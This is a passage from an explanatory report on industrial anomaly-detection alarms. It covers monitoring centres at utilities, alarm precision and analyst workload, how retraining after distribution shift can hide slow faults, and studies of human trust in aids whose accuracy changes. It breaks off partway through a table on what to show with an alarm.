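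The article has no figures for false alerts, and both examples are tests on old data. In May 2017, an air hose came off a valve on a feedwater heater, and one of the reactors had to reduce power. That summer, a leaking heater tube cut another reactor to 80% power. When the developers ran the model on the recorded data, it detected both problems, and it would have detected the second weeks ahead. These tests are evidence that the model can detect such faults, but they don't show how many other alerts the engineers would have had to review in the same weeks. Two Curtiss-Wright employees wrote the article, and the company had just acquired the right to sell the software.

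*Condition monitoring and early diagnostics methodologies for hydropower plants* (2019) lists five anomalies detected during a 16-month trial at two plants, with staff feedback on each. Staff marked three as not relevant (two about efficiency and one about generator vibration), and a fourth was still under investigation. The fifth concerned gas in a high-voltage transformer. The plant's own gas monitor had recorded rising values without raising a warning, and staff used the new alert to schedule maintenance. Five alerts in 16 months are little work to review, so even one useful alert could justify the system.

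Where alerts are more numerous, a plant can rank them and send only the top of the list. *From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the French electricity producer EDF. It checks forecasts of the next day's production rather than equipment, so the experts who receive the alerts look for bad data or implausible plans. The software compares each forecast's 48 half-hourly values with about three years of history, and once a day it e-mails the experts a short list of the most abnormal cases. The main difficulty had been the volume of alarms, and the experts reported that the daily list made their reviews more efficient. Most of the remaining false alerts come from conditions unlike those in the training data. Vautier and colleagues do not report how many alerts the experts received before or after the change, or what share were correct.

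Ranking limits how many alerts engineers have to check, but it does not make the alerts more accurate. Suppose an engineer gets the ten highest-ranked alerts every morning. If the plant has only one real fault that day, at least nine of the alerts are false. On a day with 15 faults, when the plant may most need help, the list leaves out at least five of them, however good the ranking is.

### Monitoring centres

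The US utility Entergy opened a monitoring centre near Houston in 2002. Power Magazine's *Entergy’s “big catch”* describes the centre in about 2008, when its pattern recognition software covered 36 generating units. Nine specialists staffed the centre around the clock, two to a shift. One of each pair had a background in operations and the other in instruments or maintenance. Most of the specialists had 20 to 30 years of experience.

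When the software flagged an anomaly, the specialist compared the readings with calculated values, past trends and similar machines to decide whether the cause was a bad instrument, a change in the process or a fault. The specialist then searched the maintenance system to see if the plant's staff already knew about the problem. If they didn't, the centre sent an e-mail about a minor problem and phoned the control room about a critical one. The centre also kept a daily list of units due to start, stop or undergo tests.

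This process could be fast. On 13 December 2007, the software flagged rising vibration in a generator bearing at Entergy's Waterford plant at 12:59 p.m., and in a second bearing at 1:39. The readings were still below the plant's alarm limit. The specialist phoned the control room, and by 3:20 a vibration expert was on the way to the plant. Operators began shutting down the unit at 5:48, less than five hours after the first alert. Inspectors later found a crack running halfway around the generator shaft. Entergy's staff believed the shaft would have broken before the shutdown already planned for that night.

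Duke Energy, another US utility, has used predictive software since 2004. *Duke Energy Predictive Analytic Success Story*, an undated page from the software's vendor, AVEVA, says that five analysts use more than 11,000 models to monitor 87% of Duke's generating fleet. Other staff build the models and run the computers. EPRI Journal's *Getting the Right Information to the Right Person at the Right Time* (2018) reports that Duke's centres made more than 400 useful finds in 2017.

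The centre can detect problems that plant staff miss, but it relies on them to inspect the equipment. In one case, the centre's analysts saw that an 11,000-horsepower motor was running a few degrees warmer than expected for its load and the weather, which nobody at the plant had noticed. They asked plant staff to check an air filter that was not due for replacement for several months. The filter was clogged with dust from a dirt road beside a construction site.

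GE's centre in Atlanta supports GE's own turbines and also serves other companies' plants. In 2014, more than 50 engineers there analysed over 35,000 alarms from more than 1,500 gas turbines and generators (GE, 2015). GE counts 132 prevented outages that year and estimates that its customers saved $70 million. By the time of a later Power Magazine interview, *How Monitoring and Diagnostics Centers Benefit the Power Industry*, the centre had about 100 staff and monitored around 1,000 plants. Technicians take the next alert from a shared queue and first check that the data are sound, since failed sensors are among the most common findings. They solve the problems they can and pass the rest to specialists in a particular technology, who advise the customer.

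Eggart says in the Power Magazine interview that a combustion expert at one plant may see a particular failure once in a lifetime, whereas an expert at the centre may see it several times. This is a good argument for centres. In Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, people used a good aid well only when they learned whether their decisions had been right, and a centre can collect far more outcomes than a single plant. But its analysts learn from those outcomes only if the plants report what they found.

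A centre can also notice when a plant's own automation has failed. *Seeing Failures Before They Happen*, by Gündoğdu, Çelik and colleagues at the Turkish power producer Enerjisa Üretim, describes the company's own centre. In the first week of a pilot with early-warning thresholds, bearings on two pumps at the Tufanbeyli plant ran hot. Neither pump had received its scheduled lubrication. On one, the running-hours counter had frozen, so the maintenance system never ordered the work. On the other, the counter worked but the order still did not appear. The company says early repair avoided €30,000 to €40,000 in costs. It does not report how many of the centre's other warnings were false.

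### The month before Duke inspected its turbine

Duke's best-known find took much longer than Entergy's. The software picked up a very small step in the vibration of a steam turbine that Duke had recently rebuilt. The plant's operators did not see the change. Staff at the monitoring centre saw it and were concerned, but they thought the machine might be settling in. A month later the vibration took another small step. Duke's evaluation team concluded that something was wrong and worked with the plant to take the turbine offline. The inspection found that the turbine was shedding small pieces of its blades, which had changed its balance.

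Greg Augspurger, the centres' technical manager, told EPRI Journal that the turbine would probably have torn itself apart, at a cost of up to $35 million. This is probably the 2016 event that AVEVA credits with saving over $34 million.

Waiting was risky but may have been reasonable. If stopping and opening the turbine cost $1 million (an invented figure), waiting a month would be cheaper only if the chance of a $35 million failure in that month was below about 3%. A single small step in a newly rebuilt machine can have a harmless cause, and many such steps must lead to nothing, but the second step made a harmless cause less likely. At Waterford, the vibration kept rising from hour to hour, which gave staff much better grounds for acting the same day.

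The software gave its warning a month before anyone opened the turbine, so the warning's usefulness depended on what people did with it. EPRI Journal does not say whether the centre told the plant about the first step or how likely its staff thought a failure was. The story is known because it ended well. If the turbine had failed in the third week, the story would have been about staff who saw a warning and did not act on it.

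### How often the alerts are right in use

Augspurger also gave the most informative public figures on precision. About 1% of alarms from Duke's software lead analysts to open a case, and 70% of those cases are actionable, so the plant can act on about 0.7% of alarms.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the analysts' workload. If each of the 400 finds in 2017 was one actionable case from one alert, the software produced about 57,000 alerts that year, or roughly 157 a day. Five analysts who each worked 220 days a year would each have had about 52 alerts per working day, with about nine minutes for each alert if they did nothing else. The invented company with 10,000 models, 102 alerts a day and a precision just under 2% was therefore fairly similar to a real centre.

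The 0.7% only approximates the precision. One fault can set off many alerts, and if analysts open a single case for all of them, the share of alerts caused by real faults is higher than 0.7%. An actionable case may also need only a new sensor. The figure leaves out any real faults among the alerts that analysts discarded. If one in a thousand of those alerts was a real fault, Duke's analysts would have dismissed more than 50 faults in 2017.

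The load appears to be much lighter at GE, at around three alarms per engineer per working day. GE's software looks for more than 150 known ways that equipment fails, so an alarm may arrive with a likely cause attached. GE may also count only alarms that have passed an earlier filter. It is unclear what share of the alarms were useful. GE's press release gives two totals for how often the company helped customers in 2014, 3,087 and more than 8,000, and doesn't explain the difference. Those totals would equal about 9% and 23% of the number of alarms, but customers also ask for help when there has been no alarm.

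*Digital Twin Models and Interfacing with Real-Time Sensing* (Boche, 2022), a set of slides from EPRI, states that over 90% of alarms from pattern recognition software result in model retraining. The figure appears on a slide about monitoring gas turbines, with no sample, period or method. It measures how often staff retrain a model after an alarm, which is different from how often the alarm was false. Staff may retrain a model because it was badly built, but also because it correctly detected a harmless change, such as unusually cold weather or a new part, in which case the alert was a nuisance in the terms used earlier. The remaining alarms did not necessarily indicate faults either. The slide presents the figure as a weakness of existing software and compares that software with a newer approach EPRI was developing, which is a reason to treat the figure as a rough impression from the industry.

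*Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts who monitor vibration in process plants find fewer than 20% of alarms informative. The researchers interviewed analysts at two large companies in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier. Most of these alarms come from limits that analysts set for each component rather than from models of normal behaviour, so low precision is not unique to machine learning. The analysts particularly wanted fewer false alarms from faulty cables and sensors, and better estimates of how serious a fault is.

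Low precision also causes delay. Farber and colleagues say that anomalies flagged at a nuclear plant often wait days or weeks to be examined, that a monitoring centre typically has tens to hundreds pending, and that false positives are a primary cause. Their description is general, with no measured waiting times or count of plants, though they worked with the utility Florida Power and Light. A centre with too few analysts could also have a long queue, even if its alerts were fairly precise.

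A backlog can delay an alert until after the failure it predicts. If 100 anomalies are pending and analysts clear ten a day in order of arrival, each new one waits ten days. The neural network tested on data from Cooper Nuclear Station gave eight days' notice of a fan failure, so with that backlog an analyst would have opened the alert two days after the fan broke. Sorting by urgency helps only if analysts can tell which anomalies are urgent before examining them.

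Monitoring more equipment could lengthen the queue of alerts. *Continuous Online Monitoring for Process Anomaly Detection and Predictive Maintenance* (Farber and Agarwal, 2024) describes a tool that automatically sorts a nuclear plant's sensors into groups and builds a model for each. It produced over 1,000 groups covering more than 1,500 sensors, including some in systems that plants usually don't model. If each group had a 1% chance of a false alert on a given day, one plant would get about ten false alerts a day. A single real problem can also trigger several alerts. In the paper's example, four groups detected the same condenser problem, which an analyst would want to see as one case.

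Software may take over part of the analysts' checking. Löwenmark and colleagues built assistants that use large language models to search past fault notes, maintenance orders and sensor records for similar cases. An experienced analyst helped evaluate them, and the researchers call the results preliminary. If such an assistant reduces the work in each check, analysts can examine more alerts, but they also have to judge whether the assistant dismissed the right ones.

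The accounts from Duke, Entergy, GE and Enerjisa describe finds, and the savings they report are estimates based on what would have happened otherwise. None of them gives the number of faults that the software missed, true alerts that analysts dismissed or warnings that a plant received and ignored. A buyer therefore cannot tell from these accounts whether a centre with 400 finds missed 20 failures or 400.

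### Whether a centre protects the plant's trust

People who favour monitoring centres can argue that plant staff will keep trusting the alerts because analysts pass on only the good ones. Duke's figures support the point about filtering. About 70% of the cases that analysts pass on call for action, whereas only about 0.7% of alerts would if they all went straight to the plant. In the simulated plant, people busy with an extra task mostly ignored alarms at 10% precision and mostly obeyed them at 70%. If plant staff are similar, they should take the centre's calls far more seriously than raw alerts.

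The false alerts still take up the time of the centre's analysts, and the precision of the alerts they receive is now far below the lowest that the experiments tested. But checking is the analysts' main job, so it is less likely to take them away from something more important than it would be for operators, and they already have the trends and tools in front of them. When a missed fault costs £250,000, a 0.7% chance of one justifies spending up to £1,750 on checking an alert. Nine minutes of an analyst's time costs far less than that, so careful checking is still worthwhile for the company. Analysts may not stay careful after thousands of false alerts, however. The nurses whose alarms were rarely important responded more slowly after a run of unimportant ones, and no centre has published a comparable study of its analysts.

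A centre also adds a step at which a true alert can be lost. If analysts pass on 80% of the true alerts they receive, and the plant acts in time on 80% of those, then 64% of true alerts lead to timely action. Sending alerts straight to the plant would be better only if its staff acted in time on more than 64% of the true ones, which seems unlikely at such low precision. The centre's advantage shrinks quickly if either group does worse. If analysts pass on 60% and the plant acts in time on half of those, the share falls to 30%. No utility seems to have published either percentage.

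Plant staff don't see the alerts that analysts discard, so they may also take a lack of alerts from the centre as a sign that all is well. This matters more if the company also reduces other checks. EPRI's *Duke Implements Equipment Reliability Process and Smart M&D Technologies* (2014) describes a plan to fit more than 30,000 sensors to over 10,000 machines, which would eliminate 50,000 manual readings a month. Remote analysts would get much more data, but plant staff would be near the machines less often to notice a smell or a leak that no sensor measures.

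Operators' trust in the centre depends on their relationship with its staff as well as on its record. Its analysts often call about a machine that looks normal to the operator and has set off no alarm, so the operator has to take a distant colleague's word that something may be wrong. Gary Barnes, who ran Entergy's centre, told Power Magazine that in the early days it took care not to seem like "Big Brother" waiting for operators to make a mistake. Its specialists visited several plants once or twice a year, invited plant staff to spend a few days at the centre and helped control rooms during start-ups. Barnes says that operators came to see the specialists as looking out for them. This is the manager's own view, without a survey or a count of how often plants followed the centre's advice. The measures are still sensible, because operators whom the centre has helped through many start-ups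 have some basis for judging its next warning.

So a centre probably spares plant staff many false alerts. But nobody seems to have compared similar plants with and without a centre to test whether it also preserves staff trust and leads staff to act on more real faults.

### Warnings that plants did not act on

Erik Verloop, an engineer at the property insurer FM Global, told EPRI Journal that he recalled cases in which a remote centre "picked up on something" but losses still ran into the tens of millions of dollars. He blamed a breakdown in communication or the operator's failure to act in time. His account is a useful correction to those of utilities and vendors, who prefer to publish the faults they caught, because an insurer hears about the failures that lead to claims.

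Verloop does not establish how common such cases are or why they happened. He names no plants, dates or numbers, and neither utilities nor regulators seem to have published a detailed investigation of such a case. His two causes are also different problems. If the message never reached someone who could act, the plant's trust in the centre was irrelevant. If an operator received the warning and did nothing, the operator may have disbelieved it, or may have believed it and delayed acting, like the staff who accepted a compressor's alarm six weeks before the machine tripped.

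The way a centre sends its warnings affects both risks. An e-mail about a minor problem interrupts nobody, but it can sit unread through a change of shift. Some plants see the centre's findings only in a regular report. In GE Vernova's *Deviation Caught*, the centre's engineers noticed rising vibration in a combustion turbine at a US power site and put it in the weekly report to discuss with the customer. The customer traced the vibration to a clutch that was not engaging properly. Weekly reporting worked for that fault, but it would have been far too slow for the generator at Waterford.

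The example also shows that plant staff may still have to find the cause after the centre has filtered the alerts. If a warning contains only "vibration is rising", they still have much to investigate and can easily justify postponing it. A plant and its centre can reduce that risk by agreeing beforehand who at the plant must answer each kind of warning, how soon, and who can order a shutdown while the readings are still below the alarm limits. If they haven't agreed who can order that shutdown, an operator who believes the centre may still keep the machine running until a conventional alarm sounds.

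## Keeping alarms valid when the plant changes

A normal behaviour model can get worse even when its software stays the same, because the plant and its surroundings change after training. This distribution shift can set off alerts on healthy machines, sometimes hundreds on the same day. The usual remedy is retraining on newer data, but if that data comes from a machine that is slowly failing, retraining makes the model classify the fault as normal.

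### Changes that make a healthy machine look faulty

Cold weather is one example. If the coldest air in the training data was at −5 °C, the model of the pump bearing has to extrapolate at −18 °C, and a healthy bearing may read far below the model's prediction. Tautz-Weinert and Watson, in *Challenges in Using Operational Data for Reliable Wind Turbine Condition Monitoring*, found that published models used three to 14 months of training data. Even a full year of data may contain no hard frost if the winter was mild.

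The choice of inputs also affects seasonal error. Tautz-Weinert and Watson modelled temperatures at four wind farms. Outside air temperature correlated only weakly with bearing temperature, so choosing inputs by correlation left it out. Models that included air temperature had less seasonal error.

New load patterns can have the same effect as weather. A power station that used to run steadily may start shutting down every night and so spend hours in conditions that the training data hardly cover. *Inter-turbine Modelling of Wind-Farm Power using Multi-task Learning*, a 2025 study of a wind farm, describes turbines whose output was deliberately limited, turbines standing still in a good wind, and turbines running above their rated power. The reasons were typically technical or commercial. A model that predicts power from wind speed would give a large residual in all three cases.

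A change of fuel also changes the readings. Wet biomass gives less heat per tonne than dry biomass, so a healthy boiler burns more of it for the same output. A replacement part may behave differently from the old one; a new bearing, for example, may run 5 °C cooler than the worn one did.

Sensors also change. *Condition Monitoring with Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Vestas wind turbines, shows the effect of recalibration on a turbine with three blade-load sensors. From 2021, one sensor's readings shifted relative to the turbine's power output, while the other two stayed consistent. The turbine then appeared to produce the same power from less wind.

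The cause of a change is often hard to find afterwards. At one of the wind farms that Tautz-Weinert and Watson studied, the highest temperature of a bearing dropped suddenly from 78 °C to 73 °C. They suspected sensor drift, unreported maintenance or a change in how the turbine was run, but had no records to show which it was. Wear was unlikely because it would have raised the temperature gradually.

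A frost pushes the model's inputs outside the range it was trained on, but the physics of the pump stays the same. Recalibrating a sensor changes the relationship between the readings, so the same load and weather now go with a different temperature. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review, calls a changed relationship concept drift and lists ageing equipment and deteriorating sensors among its causes. But plants buy detectors partly to find ageing equipment, so a method that adapted to every kind of drift would hide some faults.

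### A cold spell in a large fleet

Some years before 2018, Arctic air from the polar vortex set off many unexpected alarms at Duke Energy's monitoring centres. Greg Augspurger, their technical manager, told EPRI Journal about the alarms and said staff had to retrain the software to treat such low equipment temperatures as normal.

Retraining was right if the machines were healthy, but EPRI Journal does not report how many alarms there were or how staff confirmed that each machine was merely cold. A retrained model without air temperature among its inputs will also raise no alarm for the same cold readings on a mild day, when they might be a sign of a fault.

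On an ordinary day, the invented company with 10,000 models gets 1.8 true alerts and about 100 false ones. If a cold spell sets off 5% of the models, it adds 500 alerts, nearly all of them false. Precision falls from about 2% to 0.3% in a day, and analysts have to open more than 330 alerts for each real fault, instead of 57.

The same cold air reaches hundreds of machines at once, so their models' errors occur together. An estimate that treats the errors as independent would miss this. With 10,000 independent models and a false alarm rate of 1%, there would be about 100 false alerts a day. A day with more than 130 would occur about once in two years, and a day with 600 would practically never occur.

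Annual averages also hide the problem. Ten such days a year would raise the average number of false alerts from 100 a day to 114, and precision over the whole year would still be about 1.6%. But if analysts can open 150 alerts a day, a five-day cold spell would leave them with a backlog of about 2,260, which would take almost seven weeks to clear. If the same 500 machines raise alerts every day and analysts treat each machine's repeated alerts as one case, the backlog would clear in under a week.

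Requiring an anomaly to last two days would not prevent false alarms caused by cold weather, because the cold can last that long too. Comparing similar machines in the same weather would work better.

### How retraining can hide a fault

Suppose the pump bearing is wearing out, and each month its temperature rises another half a degree above what is normal for its load and the weather. The model's typical error is 2 °C and its threshold is four times that, so it raises an alert when the residual passes 8 °C. If nobody retrains the model, this happens after 16 months.

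Now suppose the software retrains itself every month on the latest three months of data. Its predictions rise as the bearing wears, lagging by at most two and a half months, so the residual never exceeds about 1.3 °C and the model gives no warning. The first sign of trouble is the conventional alarm at 90 °C, which sounds after three years, on a hot afternoon at full load. The retrained model would raise an alert only if the bearing heated up by more than 3 °C a month.

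*Staying Alive* (2025) shows part of this mechanism in tests of ways to update neural networks on a refinery fractionator, a column that separates oil products. While a flow sensor for heavy naphtha drifted, full retraining cut the network's squared prediction error by about 15%, from 0.200 to 0.169. This improves prediction but may make the fault harder to detect, because a smaller error means a smaller residual from the faulty sensor, though the drift test did not measure missed alarms.

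Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, directly measured fault detection using data from two test facilities where air and water flow through pipes and staff introduced faults on purpose. One method they tested, AdaBN, adjusts a neural network to each new batch of data by recalculating the averages and spreads the network uses internally. If the batch contains a fault, the method adjusts to the fault too.

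The paper's own method, TARD, divides the signals into control variables, such as the flow of air into the system, and measurements, such as pressures further along. It adapts only to the control variables. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1.

| Fault | No adaptation | AdaBN, adapting to all signals | TARD, adapting to control variables |
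|---|---|---|---|
| Air leakage | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Water line blockage | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Open bypass | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Diverted flow | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

For the air leak, adapting to everything was much worse than not adapting, but accuracy was 0.81 in both cases, so a buyer looking only at accuracy would have seen no difference. For diverted flow, the model without adaptation was nearly useless, and even the crude method of adapting to everything helped a lot. A plant therefore can't avoid the problem by never updating its models.

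Adapting only to control variables is promising, but it works only if faults don't change those variables. A controller often compensates for a fault, as in the district heating substation where a valve probably opened wide because a pump had failed. Sun and Fink avoid this problem at one facility by treating valve positions as measurements, but a plant would have to decide for each signal whether it is a control variable or a measurement. Recalibrating a pressure sensor also doesn't change the control variables, so the method can't adapt to it without retraining.

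### Checking whether conditions are new

The simplest safeguard is a novelty check, which measures how far new data lie from the training data. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) at Idaho National Laboratory studied such measures using data from the circulating water systems of nuclear plants. One measure was the Chebyshev distance, the largest difference between two data points on any one variable after all variables are put on a common scale. They compared a model's prediction error on a data point with the Chebyshev distance from that point to the nearest training point.

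Distance to the nearest training point is a better test for new operating conditions than a separate range for each sensor, because separate ranges miss new combinations of familiar values. If a pump's training data include nights at −5 °C only at half load, and full load only on warm days, then full load at −5 °C is within both ranges even though the pump has never run that way.

A novelty check can easily flag the faults that the detector is meant to find. Readings from an overheating bearing are far from the training data, so software that ignored alerts whenever the data were new would ignore the alert about the bearing. The check should therefore use only operating conditions, such as load and air temperature, and leave out the temperatures of the parts the detector monitors. It will then flag an unusual frost but not a recalibrated sensor, because recalibration doesn't change the load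 or the weather.

Other methods look for changes in the data over time. Tautz-Weinert and Watson found that comparing monthly maximums and percentiles was adequate for detecting sudden steps. Gradual changes, such as those from a slowly wearing bearing, are harder to detect. According to the 2026 review, methods that compare successive windows of data can respond slowly when each window closely resembles the last.

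The plant must also decide what to do when conditions are new. *Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends pausing anomaly detection while the software retrains on data from the new normal conditions. It adds that a plant that records changes to its process settings can schedule the retraining in advance. This works for a planned change of fuel. Relying on software to detect the change is riskier, because a fault can look like a new operating condition.

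A plant can estimate the cost of suspending the detector. If the company mutes the 500 models affected by the cold, it saves 500 checks a day, or £100,000 at £200 each. Those models would normally raise 5% of the company's true alerts, or 0.09 a day. If each lost alert means a missed fault costing £250,000, muting costs an average of £22,500 a day. Muting is therefore cheaper unless cold weather makes faults more than about four times as common. Cold weather might do that for pipes that can freeze, so the company should keep those alerts on.

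### Tracking false alarms by season and machine

A fleet-wide false alarm rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one machine in winter. Liu and colleagues got very different false alarm rates at different wind farms using the same setting. A plant can detect such differences by recording the machine, the load, the weather and what was eventually found for each alert.

However, these records accumulate slowly. A machine with a false alarm rate of 1% a day produces about 0.9 false alerts in a 90-day winter. If cold weather doubles the rate, it produces about 1.8, and one winter's count is too small to tell the two rates apart. Pooling 100 similar machines makes the difference much clearer, at about 90 false alerts compared with 180, but one cold week could account for most of it. The pooled records may then not show how the machines behave in a normal winter.

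Tracking false alerts also depends on someone checking which alerts were false. If analysts close alerts as "cold weather" without checking, the records will show that cold weather causes false alerts whether or not it does. A rising number of alerts from one machine may also mean that the machine is wearing out. Engineers can use the count to decide where to look, but it is not enough by itself to justify retraining the model.

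### Retraining with an engineer's approval

Some systems retrain without human approval. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (2025) describes a method for water networks that retrains the model on the most recent data once it detects drift. This keeps the model current and takes almost no staff time. But if contamination built up slowly and the software classed it as drift, the retrained model could treat contaminated water as normal.

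Requiring an engineer's approval is safer if the engineer has good evidence from outside the model, such as a maintenance record showing a new bearing, a reading from a second thermometer, or an inspection. The recent data alone are weak evidence, because a worn bearing and a recalibrated sensor can produce the same curve.

Choosing healthy data is also difficult. According to *Clustering algorithms for multivariate wind farm SCADA data filtering* (2026), turbine records contain many outliers and special operating modes, typically without labels. The most effective automatic filter in the study worked best after people had removed the most obvious anomalies by hand.

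An engineer who has too many retrainings to approve may approve them all without checking. If the company wants to retrain all 500 models after a cold spell, spending ten minutes on each would take an engineer 83 hours. If staff retrained after every alert, about two in every hundred retrainings would train a model on a real fault, given the company's usual precision of 2%. An EPRI slide suggests that staff do retrain after more than 90% of alarms.

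Keeping the old model makes approval more reliable. The 2026 review describes a framework in which one model is live and another idle, so that engineers can validate an update before it takes over. A plant could also keep the first model permanently. If the first model predicts 72 °C for the pump bearing on a hot afternoon at full load and the latest one predicts 80 °C, then successive retrainings have raised the temperature that counts as normal by 8 °C. Each monthly half-degree increase would have looked harmless. An engineer would then have to explain the whole 8 °C, for example by a new type of bearing, before approving another update.

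### Testing on healthy periods the model has not seen

A retrained model needs a new test before staff rely on it, and how hard that test is depends largely on which data engineers set aside for it. If they set aside random hours, nearly every test hour is close in time to a training hour with almost the same load and weather, so the model does well. Setting aside a whole winter or year is a much better test of how the model will do in the next one.

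Ifeanyi and Coble (2025), in *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, used data from Hope Creek, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, to test methods for detecting debris on the screen of a cooling-water pump. Each sample covered 69 signals over ten days. They trained three models on healthy data only: PCA, an autoencoder and a deep centred embedding, which is a neural network that maps healthy samples close to a central point and scores new samples by their distance from it.

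All three did very well when the training and test samples came from the same year. Ifeanyi and Coble then tested models trained on 2014 data with data from 2018, when the plant's readings had a different distribution. PCA did worst. The autoencoder classified most healthy samples correctly but had trouble detecting the clogged screens, so testing it only on healthy data would have overstated its performance.

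The deep centred embedding separated healthy from faulty samples perfectly, but only after the researchers adjusted its threshold. The paper does not explain how they chose the new one. If they used the 2018 fault labels, a plant could not have done the same, because it would not yet have known which samples were faulty. So the network's scores still ranked the samples correctly after four years, but the old threshold no longer worked.

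The test also used only 18 healthy and four faulty samples from 2018. Perfect results on so few samples are consistent with an actual false alarm rate of about 15% and an actual detection rate of only about 50%. Each faulty sample ran from five days before the maintenance report to five days after it, so the test shows that the method can recognise the episode but not that it would have given a warning in time.

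Tautz-Weinert and Watson got many false alarms when they calibrated alarm thresholds on one turbine that had needed no replacements. They recommend that a new wind farm repeat training and evaluation during its first months until staff have confidence in the results.

Even a well-designed test covers only changes that have already happened. A model that passes on last winter's data may fail in a colder winter, and past data cannot show how it will perform with a fuel the plant has never burned.

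### What people do when accuracy changes

An analyst who has learned to trust a model may get hundreds of bad alerts in a week before engineers fix it. Several researchers have studied how people respond to such changes by varying an aid's accuracy while people were using it.

In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), students classified ships with automated advice. They learned after each decision whether the advice had been right, but nobody warned them when its accuracy changed. In one experiment, the accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions. In another, it started at 90%, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 decisions, and returned to 90% for the last 80.

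The students' estimates of the aid's accuracy moved in the right direction but lagged and never fully caught up. A spell of poor advice lowered their estimates even after the advice had improved. They accepted advice more often when they thought the aid was better than they were. This conflicts with the experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, who found no such effect of self-confidence. Poor advice also widened the gap between how accurate the students thought the aid was and how often they accepted its advice.

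In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues at Dalhousie University in Canada changed accuracy more gradually. People judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange, with help from an aid. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Trust fell in both groups, even the one whose aid became perfect. *Most people don't trust automation and it gets worse*, a post on the university's blog, suggests that people who start with a poor aid stop checking it and so don't notice the improvement. That can be only part of the explanation, because this group's answers improved along with the aid, so they must still have been using its advice.

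*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) repeated the task online with 80 people to measure dependence directly. Participants answered first, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. Dependence was the share of disagreements in which they switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about two percentage points for each ten-point improvement in one group's aid and fell by about three for each ten-point decline in the other's. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant alone. Stated trust did not change in either group.

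So people's dependence on the aid rose and fell with its accuracy, but by only a fifth to a third as much. Even that may overstate what they learned about the aid. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of those answers. They would then switch to the aid's answer more often even if their opinion of it had not changed.

Participants in that experiment got no feedback on their answers. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed participants the correct answer after every image. People whose aid started out perfect and got worse trusted it more throughout than people whose aid started out worse and improved, even at the end, when the first group's aid was no better than chance. Holland and Neyedli had expected trust to follow accuracy instead. The first group's results also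 fell more steeply than the second group's rose, which suggests that the first group kept following the aid's advice.

### Early failures and recovery

That experiment suggests that the first period with an aid matters most, but a study of single failures found no clear effect of timing. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated self-driving car. In the third of three drives, the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by about 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

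Ebinger and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed. One study found that late failures damaged trust more, but it measured trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh. Another found that early failures damaged trust more, but it added up ratings over the session and stopped before people had recovered from the late failures.

These results may be compatible with those of Holland and Neyedli. The drivers had already driven for half an hour without a serious failure, so an "early" swerve was not their first impression. However, the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the system. Two brief swerves also differ greatly from 50 trials with a useless aid. A poor start probably does more lasting harm than a short failure in a system that people already know.

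The drivers' trust recovered fully within the 15-minute drive, but it took longer to return than to fall. Their attention to the road rose and fell about equally fast. *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* found a similar asymmetry over five tasks with a robot. When the robot was always unreliable, trust fell significantly between most tasks, but when it was always reliable, only the first gain between tasks was significant.

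No study seems to have measured how plant staff respond as a detector gets worse and then improves. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 17 serving military aviators with automation that was right 70% or 90% of the time, but aviators in a simulator work much faster than plant analysts. The experiments also used aids that were right at least 30% of the time, so they didn't test anything close to a fall from 2% to 0.3%.

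The evidence doesn't settle whether false alarms wear people down or whether people sensibly discount a poor detector. Lasting effects like those that Hutchinson and colleagues found fit the first explanation. But someone who judges a detector only by experience will also recover slowly, because it takes many good alerts to outweigh the bad ones. People in the ship experiment did not recover within 80 decisions, even though they got an answer after each. An analyst who learns the outcome of one alert a week would need a year and a half to get that much feedback.

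A cold spell may do less harm than a slow loss of accuracy because, like the swerve, it has an obvious beginning and end, and everybody in the office knows why the alerts came. A gradual decline is harder to notice. At the company's usual precision, an analyst would have to open about 170 alerts in a row without finding a fault before bad luck became an unlikely explanation. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) also found that people's observations of such changes differed from what probability predicts.

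Engineers can spare analysts some of this by telling them when a group of models is unreliable, why, and when it has passed its tests again. Nobody seems to have tested this in a plant, but it takes little effort, and without it analysts have to work out from the alerts that the models have been fixed. First impressions matter, which is also a reason to run new models through at least one winter before sending anyone their alerts.

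## What to show with an alarm

Anyone who gets an alert has to decide whether the fault is real, where it is and how long there is to act. An alert that shows only a machine's name and an anomaly score helps little with these decisions. Extra information can make an alert quicker to check, and people in the simulated plant looked into far more alarms when they could check them. But a chart can also make a false alert more convincing.

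### Matching the display to the decision

| Decision | What the display can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Is it real? | Actual reading against the expected one | The expected reading may be wrong |
| Is it real? | Similar past cases | They help only if somebody recorded the cause |
| Is it real? | The model's confidence | It is often too high in unfamiliar conditions |
| Where is it? | Sensors that contributed most to the score | They may be showing symptoms |
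| Where is it? | Conventional alarms from the same period | An early alert may have none |
| How long is there? | A forecast or an estimated time to failure | Small errors in the trend move the date a long way |

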